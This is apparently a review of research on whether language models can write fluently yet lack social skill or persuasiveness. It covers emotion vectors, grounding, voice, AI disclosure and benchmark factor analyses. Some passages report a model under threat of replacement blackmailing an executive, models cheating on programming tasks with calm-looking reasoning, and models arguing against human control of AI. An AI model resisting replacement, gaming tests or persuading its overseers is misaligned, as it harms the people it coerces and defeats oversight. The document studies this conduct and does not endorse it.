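A model could be articulate yet unpersuasive because it is unwilling to persuade, at least in its ordinary behaviour. If it just doesn't push its views by default, a user can change that by asking. A trained refusal is more durable. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly declined to argue for extreme harms even when instructed to. Further training can still remove a refusal, as it did in GPT-4o, so refusal training protects better against ordinary users than against anyone who can retrain the model.

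If a developer extended such refusals to all persuasion, the model would be unable to help with a charity appeal or encourage someone to stop smoking. It would also be hard to train a model to give reasons when it explains but not when it persuades, since the same reasons often do both. Current refusals are much narrower. When told to argue for statements that would undermine human control of AI, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of the time.

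A model's unwillingness to persuade is also least useful as a safeguard when the model has aims of its own. If persuading its supervisors would serve those aims, it would have a reason to try, and nothing in the experiments on refusal suggests that it would have lost the ability.

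## Do models have anything that acts like emotion?

EVR could suggest sensible ways out of an awkward situation but still ruined his own affairs, apparently because emotion no longer guided his choices. To fail in the same way, a language model would first need an internal signal that acts like emotion, one that represents what a situation means and changes what the model does next. Researchers call this a functional emotion. The term describes an effect on behaviour and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

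### How Anthropic found emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for functional emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time. They started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "smug". For each word, they had Claude write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour's new fence. The stories had to convey the emotion through what the character did, said and sensed, without naming it.

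They then ran all 205,200 stories through the model and recorded its activity about two-thirds of the way through its layers. In each story they averaged the activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They averaged again over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average for all 171:

d<sub>e</sub> = μ<sub>e</sub> − μ

Here μ<sub>e</sub> is the average activity for emotion *e*, and μ is the average across emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as having characters and a plot. Some of what remains may still have nothing to do with emotion, so they also recorded the model's activity on unemotional dialogues and found the main patterns in it, enough to account for half of its variation. They removed those patterns as well:

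v<sub>e</sub> = d<sub>e</sub> − Σ<sub>k</sub> (d<sub>e</sub> · p<sub>k</sub>) p<sub>k</sub>

where p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on are the patterns from the unemotional dialogues. The result, v<sub>e</sub>, is an emotion vector. Researchers can check how strongly the model's activity matches it at any point in a text, or use it to steer the model.

### What the vectors respond to and what they change

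To check that a vector like this detects more than emotional vocabulary, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message from a user who has taken Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector grew more active just before Claude's reply, and the "calm" vector less active. In another version, the user feels great and asks for more pills. The "terrified" vector was more active when this user had taken 8,000 milligrams than when they had taken 1,000, although the message was equally cheerful. So the vector was responding to a danger the user hadn't noticed. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) found something similar in six models, whose internal activity perfectly distinguished emotional from neutral passages even when they contained no emotion words.

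The vectors also predicted what Claude preferred. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher when their descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly (a correlation of 0.71) and lower when they activated the "hostile" vector more strongly (−0.74).

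They then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, a 212-point gain means that an activity previously chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time. Because the researchers added the vectors while the model read the descriptions of the activities, steering may have worked partly by changing how the model interpreted the descriptions, which could change its choices without changing its preferences.

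Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned of an executive's affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the same amount of the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. The two vectors had similar effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly.

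Two results from these experiments matter for social skill. When steering toward "desperate" made the model cheat, its written reasoning sometimes stayed composed, so a functional emotion can change a model's behavior without affecting its language. Strong steering toward "angry" made the model worse at blackmail, because it told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

### Whose emotion, and for how long?

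The vectors mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. If Claude is telling a story, that may be a character's emotion. The vectors don't seem to record a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more lasting signal by training a classifier on dialogues in which speakers hid their emotions or talked about something else. It identified the hidden emotions 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But its responses to ordinary documents were weak, and the strongest were to passages with little emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

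They therefore found no persistent emotional state in the model's activity. They note that a model may not need one, because its attention heads can recover the relevant emotion from earlier in a conversation when needed. They make no claim about whether the model feels anything.

The model has one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is currently speaking and another, almost unrelated set for the emotion of the other speaker. Neither set is permanently tied to Claude or to the user. When a user wrote something upsetting or rude, the "loving" vector became more active as Claude's turn began, regardless of the user's emotion. Comforting someone requires this kind of separation, because people who are frightened rarely want the reply to sound frightened too.

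### Do other models have them?

Other teams have looked for the same vectors in models that anyone can download, mostly comparing the layout of the vectors with the way people rate emotions. People's ratings vary mainly in valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). In Claude, the direction in which the vectors differed most correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, and the second direction correlated at 0.66 with arousal.

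Valence has replicated well in two much smaller models. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. Valence emerged only in the second half of the layers in Apertus, while in Gemma it was strong in the early layers and then faded. The correlations for arousal depended on which model had written the stories. They reached 0.41 to 0.45 with stories by Gemma but never exceeded 0.21 with stories by Apertus.

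*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed the original method most closely, using Claude to generate another 205,200 stories. Hollowell ran them through Gemma 2 27B, which had only been pretrained. The correlation with valence was 0.72, which suggests that models learn this structure from human text and don't need post-training for it. The correlation with arousal reached 0.67, but only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell didn't count it as replicated.

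Hollowell also found that much of the structure is already in the numbers a model assigns to individual words, before any layer has processed them. A map of emotions that resembles the human one may therefore reflect little more than word meanings. Sofroniew and colleagues weren't surprised by the resemblance. The steering experiments are much better evidence of functional emotions.

Neither replication included steering, but *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) steered nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. An independent classifier detected the intended change of emotion in 37 of 40 cases. However, opposite emotions were poorly separated. Even in the best case, the vectors for "happy" and "sad" pointed in somewhat similar directions. Jeong suggests that small models may organise emotions less clearly. The method may also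 contribute, because Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text instead of the average across emotions. This leaves in whatever all emotional text has in common, which makes the vectors look more alike.

### What happens when researchers weaken them?

To make a model resemble EVR or the psychopathic offenders, researchers would have to stop emotion from guiding its behavior without destroying its knowledge of emotion. That may be difficult, because the same vectors seem to contribute to both.

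Evidence for this comes from models that accept pictures as well as text. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, extracted vectors for six emotions. Removing all six while a model processed photographs of faces impaired its recognition of emotions much more than removing the same number of random directions did. This lesion therefore damages knowledge that EVR kept. It may spare other abilities, since steering with the vectors changed one model's judgement of emotion in 47% of photographs but its judgement of gender in only 2%.

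A more precise intervention might work better. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the early-to-middle layers mostly represent the emotion in the text the model is reading, while later layers represent the emotion that will shape its reply. Removing an emotion only from the later layers might leave a model able to recognise distress but less inclined to respond to it. To check this guess, researchers would have to test both recognition and response after the same intervention.

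Subtracting an emotion vector, which pushes the model away from that emotion, hints at what might happen if the emotion were weaker. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from someone who believed their paintings predicted disasters. Normally, Claude disagreed politely and suggested a way to test the belief. With the "loving" vector added, it encouraged the delusion. With "loving" subtracted, it gave much the same arguments as usual, but more bluntly. With "calm" subtracted, it swore at the user, announced that they were psychotic and told them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist. Across all the test messages, subtracting "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

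This is close to a model that stays articulate while handling people badly. The blunt reply was fluent and well organised, and was worse only in tact. But harsher replies aren't necessarily less persuasive. Someone who half doubts their own delusion might find the blunt version more convincing, and the scores rate only the replies, so they don't show how a reader would respond.

Stronger steering can damage a model's language, and how much depends on the model. When Jeong increased the dose tenfold, the perplexity of text from one version of Llama rose from 15 to 1,870, which means the text had become gibberish. A version of Gemma 2 stayed coherent at the same dose. So a developer who wants a cold but articulate model would have to find a dose for that particular model, and there may not be one that removes enough social skill while leaving language intact.

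Removing a direction can also have little effect. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, studied two aspects of empathy in the written replies of three small models: showing an understanding of what somebody is going through, and responding with warmth. Jisun found a direction for each and removed it from every layer. Removing the direction for understanding lowered an automatic classifier's score for understanding in only one model, Gemma. Gemma's scores for warmth stayed near the maximum. The classifier was too crude to detect small changes in understanding, so the other models may have had small losses that went undetected. Still, it seems that a model can often write an empathetic reply without the direction researchers had associated with empathy.

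One reason may be that information about emotion is spread over many of a model's neurons and layers, as Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) found in *Emotions Where Art Thou*. The information took a similar form across several languages. They could change which emotion a model detected in a sentence while preserving the rest of the sentence's meaning.

### How do people respond to a steered model?

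No published experiment seems to have steered a model's emotion vectors and then measured how much the model changes people's attitudes. The closest experiments measure the quality of replies or the rapport people feel.

Jisun tried to include human judges, but six volunteers comparing pairs of replies, each written so that one was clearly warmer, picked the warmer one only 23 times out of 42. They therefore couldn't be expected to notice the effects of steering. By the classifier's measure, adding the direction for warmth had some effect in Qwen, where it closed about 26% of the gap between replies to neutral messages and replies to emotional ones. It closed only 8% of the gap in Llama and 4% in Gemma.

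*From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025) steered a small Llama model towards emotional support. On a scale from 1 to 5, three human raters gave its single replies an average of 3.50 for emotional quality, compared with 2.38 for the normal model. However, the researchers report statistically reliable differences only from two other versions, one that was instructed to be supportive but not steered and one that was steered more crudely. In longer conversations, no difference was reliable. The raters read the replies as outsiders, and in the bargaining part of the study the model negotiated with another model, so the study did not test whether the steered model could persuade people.

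The best evidence from people who talked to a steered model comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers made a vector for "relationship-seeking", a mixture of simulated emotion, humour, claims of personal experience and interest in the user. They added it to a large Llama model at various strengths, or subtracted it to make the model cold and formal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

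People felt better understood by the versions that sought a relationship than by those that avoided one, by 10.3 points on a 100-point scale, and liked them more, by 5.4 points. They found both about equally helpful, and the 0.2-point difference could easily be chance. In a separate study with 297 people, steering caused no clear loss of coherence.

People felt less understood by the cold versions, although those versions were just as coherent and helpful. This is a dissociation between verbal skill and one part of social skill in a language model, as judged by the people who talked to it. It's hard to say how much emotion contributed, because the vector changed several other things too. Rapport is also different from persuasion, and the warm versions led by only 2.7 points on reliance, the measure closest to persuasion, which included acting on the model's advice. People preferred a moderate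 dose of warmth to a strong one, and the warm versions lost most of their advantage in engagement over the month.

*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) prompted models to rewrite fallacious arguments with vivid language or storytelling, and found that emotional framing made people worse at spotting the fallacies. Since prompting was enough to produce this wording, a model that writes unemotionally by default may still write a moving appeal when a user requests one.

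### Does social skill require real feeling?

Some theorists hold that emotions fundamentally result from bodily states. A model has no heartbeat or hormones, so on this view it has only the concept of fear. In Damasio's account, the patient EVR also had the concepts but lacked the bodily feelings that would have made him act on them. A model might likewise pass every test of social understanding and still treat people badly.

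*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave language models standard psychological tests and found that they did well at cognitive empathy, or understanding what others think and feel, but scored significantly below people on affective empathy, or sharing those feelings. This pattern somewhat resembles psychopathy, but the low scores may only reflect training, because tests of affective empathy usually ask people to report their own feelings and developers often train models to be cautious about claiming any.

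Claude also differs importantly from EVR in that its representations of emotions affect its choices and tone. If bodily feelings matter because they push people away from bad options, another signal that does the same could take their place. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

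The two cases of frontal damage in infancy suggest that feeling may matter more for learning social skills than for using them. But a model learns from written accounts of billions of moments in which people felt something and acted on it. It could learn the results of those feelings, such as when an apology helps and when it makes things worse, without having had them. It can't learn from text what people leave out of their writing, and nobody knows how much of social skill that includes.

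Persuasion probably depends on real feeling less than friendship or moral conduct does, as the psychopathic prisoners' success in winning release suggests. A model may be able to persuade a listener without sharing the listener's fears if it represents those fears accurately and adjusts its argument to them.

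## What difference does it make that models have no body?

A body could contribute to social skill in two ways. It gives people experiences, such as pain, hunger and touch, which they may need in order to understand what others feel and want. It also gives them a voice, a face and a physical presence to communicate with. Language models lack the experiences, and in a text conversation they lack the voice, face and presence too. But a person who is typing can't use those either, so a text experiment removes that human advantage.

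### Can a model learn bodily concepts from text?

To find out what models have missed, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 raters and the other with 3,500. Seven of the rating scales measure qualities that aren't directly about the body, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measure how strongly people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, including interoception, the sense of what is happening inside one's own body. Another five measure how much people experience it by moving a part of the body, such as a hand or foot. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini the same instructions as the human raters.

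The models' ratings correlated above 0.5 with the average human rating on most of the non-bodily scales. GPT-3.5 reached 0.90 for pleasantness. The match was weaker for the senses and weakest for movement.

People also disagree with one another about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. They found no sign of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-bodily scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales, and 2 of 20 on the movement scales.

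GPT-4 accounted for all six of those bodily matches. OpenAI had trained it on images as well as text, and its largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on the scales related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement. It explained 26% in the same comparison between Gemini, which was also trained on images, and the text-only PaLM. The companies changed much else between these models, so images may not explain all of the improvement. None of the four models had learned by moving a body, so the study can't show whether doing so would close the gap for movement. The gap may also exist because people seldom write about how they move.

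For social skill, the most important of these scales is probably interoception, since emotions involve sensations such as a racing heart or a tight stomach. GPT-4's agreement with people on this scale was only 0.11 standard deviations below their agreement with one another. The shortfall was 1.84 for GPT-3.5 and more than 3 for both Google models. Gemini's poor result suggests that learning from images isn't enough to explain GPT-4's success. GPT-4, which is now several generations old, has no internal organs, yet it came close to human judgements of which words involve internal sensations.

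Later work also suggests that models can make up some of the difference without a body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which extra training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' judgements about the senses and movement. The ratings came from people with bodies, but the models received only the numbers. Similarly, Xu and colleagues cite evidence that people born blind understand colour words in much the same way as sighted people do, though they can't have learned them by looking.

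A model may also have learned more about bodily experience than its answers show. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that 21 models differed considerably from people when the task was to list the properties of abstract concepts, but came much closer when the task was to rate the concepts. If a model leaves out the physical side of grief only because nobody asked about it, a prompt might be enough to make the model include it.

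### Does the missing experience make a model less persuasive?

Rating words is very different from changing someone's mind. Suppose a patient has stopped doing the exercises their physiotherapist recommended. A human persuader who has had a bad back may guess from experience that the patient is afraid of the pain, while a model has to infer this from what other patients have written. If the model infers this correctly, the patient may never notice the difference.

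For some kinds of persuasion, bodily experience seems to matter very little. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans to study how conversations with AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI remained about as effective when they told participants that it would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, roughly halved the length of its replies or replaced the exchange with a single message. Only an instruction to persuade without facts or arguments greatly reduced the effect. An analysis of the AI's messages also linked larger changes in belief to factual argument rather than to rapport, stories or appeals to empathy.

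Conspiracy theories are mainly claims about facts, so a model can argue against them without knowing what a racing heart feels like. It can explain, for example, why a photograph of the Moon landing has no stars in it. But getting people to act may require something else. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between how well AI conversations changed attitudes and how well they changed behaviour. In one experiment, how much people said they had learned strongly predicted changes in attitude (a correlation of 0.85) but not changes in behaviour (−0.16). A better understanding of people's feelings could therefore still help a model persuade them to act.

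### Voices and faces

Once a model speaks aloud, it can have a bad voice or poor timing. The largest study of spoken AI doing badly at persuasion concerns debt collection. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed calls that a Chinese lender made between 2021 and 2023. For one group of overdue loans, the lender randomly assigned borrowers to AI or human callers for the first four days of calls. By the end of those days, the AI had collected less than the human callers, and the gap was 12% of the overdue amount. In the first calls that borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI than with human callers, and those who promised the AI were less likely to keep their word.

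Human callers then took over the AI's cases, and the gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30. It barely shrank further over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had first heard from an AI were also slightly more likely to be late with future payments.

These callers were a poor test of whether an articulate machine can persuade by voice. They followed scripts, sorted everything a borrower said into seven categories, and had a voice that people easily recognised as synthetic. Their failure could have been due to the voice, their limited language, or borrowers' feeling that a promise to a machine doesn't count. Choi and colleagues favour the last as part of the explanation.

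More recent voice systems do better, at least in job interviews. For Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), a recruitment firm assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. AI interviews increased job offers by 12%, although professional recruiters had expected otherwise. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. A good interviewer needs some social skill to draw people out, but the AI wasn't trying to change the applicants' minds.

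A human-sounding voice doesn't always bring people closer to a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a randomised trial of text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice. The engaging voice seemed more empathetic than the neutral one, but users had more emotional conversations and revealed more about themselves when they used text. The researchers suggest that readers can imagine whatever voice suits them.

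Adding a face might not help either. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), participants rated a voice-only agent higher than a virtual human for both trust (an average of 7.5 out of 10 against 7.05) and effectiveness (8.15 against 7.2). Ratings varied a good deal between participants, and the researchers didn't report a statistical test of the differences, so they may be due to chance. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes software that attaches an animated character to a commercial voice AI, which would let researchers test the effect of a visible body while keeping the same voice.

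None of these experiments compared how persuasive the same modern model is by text, by voice and through an avatar. Research on human persuaders suggests the differences could be small. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same kind of message in text, and another in which attentive, non-judgemental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive.

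Speech could also take away an advantage that models have in writing. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' text experiments wrote replies averaging 294 words, almost instantly, and lost their lead over the best human persuaders when the researchers held them to human length and speed. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. Spoken conversation also tends to be less dense. In 957 debates between students and an AI, Jain and Wang (2026, *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*) found more words and more repetition in the spoken debates than in the typed ones. A model that speaks may therefore have to persuade with fewer facts, while the human persuaders it is compared with can use their voices too.

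### Does it matter if listeners know they are talking to an AI?

People who meet a speaker in person know that the speaker is human. Readers of a text have to guess or rely on what they are told, so researchers can keep a message the same and vary whether they tell readers that a human wrote it.

Labeling a written message as AI-generated seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label produced about one point less change than the human label, a difference that could easily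 be due to chance. Older readers reacted somewhat worse to the AI label.

Labels on live chatbots can also fail simply because users already know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved their attitudes by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. In every group, 98–99% of people knew they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information.

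A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it to argue for the policy and to hide that it was doing so. In this group the shift was only 6.3 points. The chatbot was equally articulate in all three groups, so a model can lose half its persuasiveness because of what its listeners know, with no loss of verbal skill. But anyone who wants to use a model to manipulate people has good reason to keep its instructions secret. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that models also persuade people less when those people think the models are politically biased.

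Two experiments on conspiracy theories tested whether people resist a chatbot because it isn't human by convincing some participants that they were talking to a person. The results differed. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found the conversations about equally effective whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a very similar method for theories about COVID-19 and expected the AI label to help. Instead, confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points when people thought they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought it was a person.

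Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more wary of AI on health questions and have become more wary of it generally since the earlier experiment. Participants thought the supposed human was more neutral, which statistically accounted for much of the difference. The researchers also left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those people may have been more suspicious by nature, although they were no more confident in the theories at the start.

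The biggest effect of disclosure comes from telephone sales. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did, but sold 80% fewer when they began by saying they were an AI. People who get a sales call can hang up, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required their participants to exchange at least two rounds of messages. Experiments with paid volunteers may therefore underestimate how much disclosure matters, because they leave out everyone who would have refused to talk.

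### What text hides

Text hides some of the difficulties that separate verbal skill from social skill in people. Somebody who puts people off in person with a still face or awkward timing may seem friendly in an email. A text-only model can't put people off in this way, so we can't use those cases to predict how persuasive it will be. But people who misjudge what others think or want can misread an email as badly as a conversation, and a text-only model could still have weaknesses of that kind.

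The physical difficulties could return in models that have a voice or an on-screen face. A voice assistant that keeps interrupting, or an avatar that smiles at bad news, might irritate people however well it chooses its words. These flaws would do little to prevent manipulation, because developers can improve a voice or a face without changing the underlying language model, and someone who wanted to use the model's full persuasive ability could use text instead.

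It is much less clear what happens when people know each other. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments talked to strangers, and the researchers note that messages between friends can be unusually effective. They add that rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more in courtrooms and negotiations than in a chat window. A human persuader might regain the advantage there. But people can also build a relationship with an AI. An employee who has had good advice from the same assistant every day for a year may trust it as they would a colleague, and a 14-minute chat with a stranger can't show how persuasive that assistant would be.

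## Do social and verbal scores rise together across models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from studying one model at a time, by switching off parts of it, steering it or changing its instructions. Psychologists also judge whether two abilities can separate by testing many people and seeing how the scores vary together. If people who do well on one test nearly always do well on the other, few people will have only one of the abilities. Researchers can use this method on models too, since hundreds are available and many have scores on the same tests.

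### How many abilities do the tests measure?

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, with an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50. Factor analysis asks how few underlying abilities could produce a set of correlations like this. The simplest version assumes only one:

score<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>G + ε<sub>i</sub>

Here G is the test-taker's general ability, λ<sub>i</sub> (the loading) is how strongly test *i* depends on it, and ε<sub>i</sub> is everything particular to that test. If the scores are on a standard scale, G accounts for a share λ<sub>i</sub>² of the variation in test *i*, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations, adding a second or third factor if one doesn't reproduce the correlations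 well enough. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40–50% of the variation in scores.

An early factor analysis of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), covered 29 models and 27 tasks. It found three factors, labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The language modelling factor covers predicting ordinary text and judging grammar, so it is close to formal competence. Its correlation was 0.43 with comprehension and only 0.22 with reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling.

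Predicting text is different from writing well, so this apparent dissociation between verbal skill and other abilities may not be real. A model that has learned to answer like an assistant will assign lower probabilities to the words of a typical tweet, even if its own writing is no worse.

Larger studies found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. One factor didn't fit the data well, so they added a smaller one for reading and knowledge. They suggest the general factor was stronger than in people partly because the tests were long, which reduces random error, and partly because the tests were fairly similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation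 of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor accounting for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in scores that remains after general capability. It uses principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores capturing the most variation. The first component captured about half of the variation. The second was much smaller and barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored highly on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Some of the remaining variation therefore seems to reflect what a company chose to work on.

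Even when the general factor (G) is strong, a model can score higher or lower on a test than its general ability predicts. If a test has a loading of 0.8 on G, G accounts for 64% of the variance in its scores, and the other 36% comes from other sources. Among models with the same general ability, the standard deviation of scores on that test would still be 60% as large as it is among all models.

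A bigger problem is that these studies hardly tested social skill. Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests covered mathematics, academic knowledge, reading and common sense. The benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch AI's first component mainly test science, mathematics, programming and general reasoning. The closest Burnell and colleagues came to social tests was spotting toxic comments and telling whether a film review was favourable, and models' scores on these two correlated at only 0.17. *ADELE technical blog* treats the disagreement over one factor or three as a sign that the benchmarks don't cover enough abilities. Tsvilodub and colleagues did use social tests, but the correlation of 0.68 they found across 48 models was between theory of mind and pragmatics, not between theory of mind and clear explanation.

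### Recognising emotions and responding to them

FACET, a test of emotional intelligence from May 2026, compares understanding emotions with responding well to them, two parts of social skill. The test has 480 items, each in Chinese and English. Psychologists wrote or revised the items with help from language models. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the test to nine leading models in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*.

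Of these, 300 have a correct answer. The model has to name an emotion that someone expresses or hides, predict how someone will feel, choose the best response to an awkward situation, or grade suicide risk. In one, a wife knows her husband has been deleting his messages with an ex-girlfriend. She remarks that the two are chatting very happily and asks whether she should stay out of the way. The model has to choose from a list of 62 emotions, and the right answer is dissatisfaction or anger.

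In the remaining items, the model replies to an upset user. A judge compares two models' replies at a time on how well they match the user's mood, show understanding, draw out feelings, help the user cope and sound natural. Each model's Elo rating is calculated from its wins and losses.

| Model | Accuracy, Chinese | Conversation rating, Chinese | Accuracy, English | Conversation rating, English |
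|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% | 1,088 | 57.4% | 1,041 |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 825 | 53.8% | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6% | 994 | 53.4% | 1,079 |
| Grok 4 | 57.5% | 975 | 47.1% | 1,089 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.9% | 1,054 | 44.0% | 1,164 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2% | 1,252 | 49.7% | 1,080 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 1,214 | 46.9% | 1,263 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.1% | 996 | 39.8% | 891 |
| GLM 4.5 | 46.7% | 997 | 43.7% | 1,150 |

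In Chinese, GPT-5 came second for accuracy and last for conversation, while Kimi K2 came seventh for accuracy and second for conversation. In English, GPT-5 came second for accuracy and eighth for conversation, while Kimi K2 came sixth and first. Across the nine models, the correlation between accuracy and conversation rating is −0.25 in Chinese and −0.08 in English. Both figures are sensitive to which models are included, and leaving out GPT-5 changes the Chinese one to 0.07.

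GPT-5 seems to have lost mostly because of its manner. One user had cooked an anniversary dinner for a husband who came home late without a gift, though he had recently reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao's reply addressed that contrast, while GPT-5 offered brief sympathy and then a list of possible solutions. In English, GPT-5 had the second-highest rating for helping users cope, but the lowest ratings for sounding natural and for matching their mood. A habit like this may come from post-training, and a user might be able to change it with an instruction.

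Lv and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models, as the judge. They hid the models' names and had it judge each pair of replies in both orders. They chose Gemini after comparing several candidates with three human experts on 75 questions. Its agreement with the experts was 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. GPT-5's was slightly higher, at 0.67, but Gemini was more consistent across the five qualities and better at telling natural replies from formulaic ones. Gemini's own replies came third in Chinese and seventh in English, so it didn't obviously favour itself.

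FACET does not measure verbal skill separately. It found a gap between understanding emotions and responding to them, which is closer to EVR's difficulty than to a gap between verbal and social skill. Its rankings are also out of date, because the developers of all nine models have since released newer ones.

### Newer tests

A later test with human judges ranked models very differently. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write the next line for a character in an invented scene, along with the character's thoughts about what everyone felt and wanted. At least three trained annotators judged each pair of responses, casting 17,676 votes. GPT-5.1 came first, although its predecessor had come last in Chinese on FACET. OpenAI may have improved the model's manner, or the two tests may reward different things.

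The choice of judge could also matter. Wang and colleagues had four AI models judge 152 comparisons that human experts had already labelled. The AI judges agreed with the experts 43–45% of the time, compared with 84% for human annotators. Guessing among the four possible labels would have given about 25%. None of the four judges was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and FACET's criteria were more specific, but the result is a reason to be cautious about FACET's conversation ratings.

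Wang and colleagues call social intelligence "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving, or nearly unrelated to it, because some pairs of models do about equally well on mathematics and programming but differ widely in social skill. However, they don't report a correlation, and several small models ranked near the bottom socially, as one would expect if general ability helped. Their findings about social skill itself are better supported. The annotators' most common criticisms were mostly about what a character did rather than what the model had understood. A model's rank in one setting, such as a family scene, also poorly predicted its rank in another, such as a conversation between strangers. So there may be no single social ability to compare with verbal skill.

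*PerSo* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) used 200 real arguments from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and credit any reply that changes it. Models read an opinion and a reply, then predicted the poster's resulting beliefs, emotions and intentions. In a second task, they rated how persuasive each of two replies was. A model was correct if it gave the higher rating to the reply that had changed the poster's mind.

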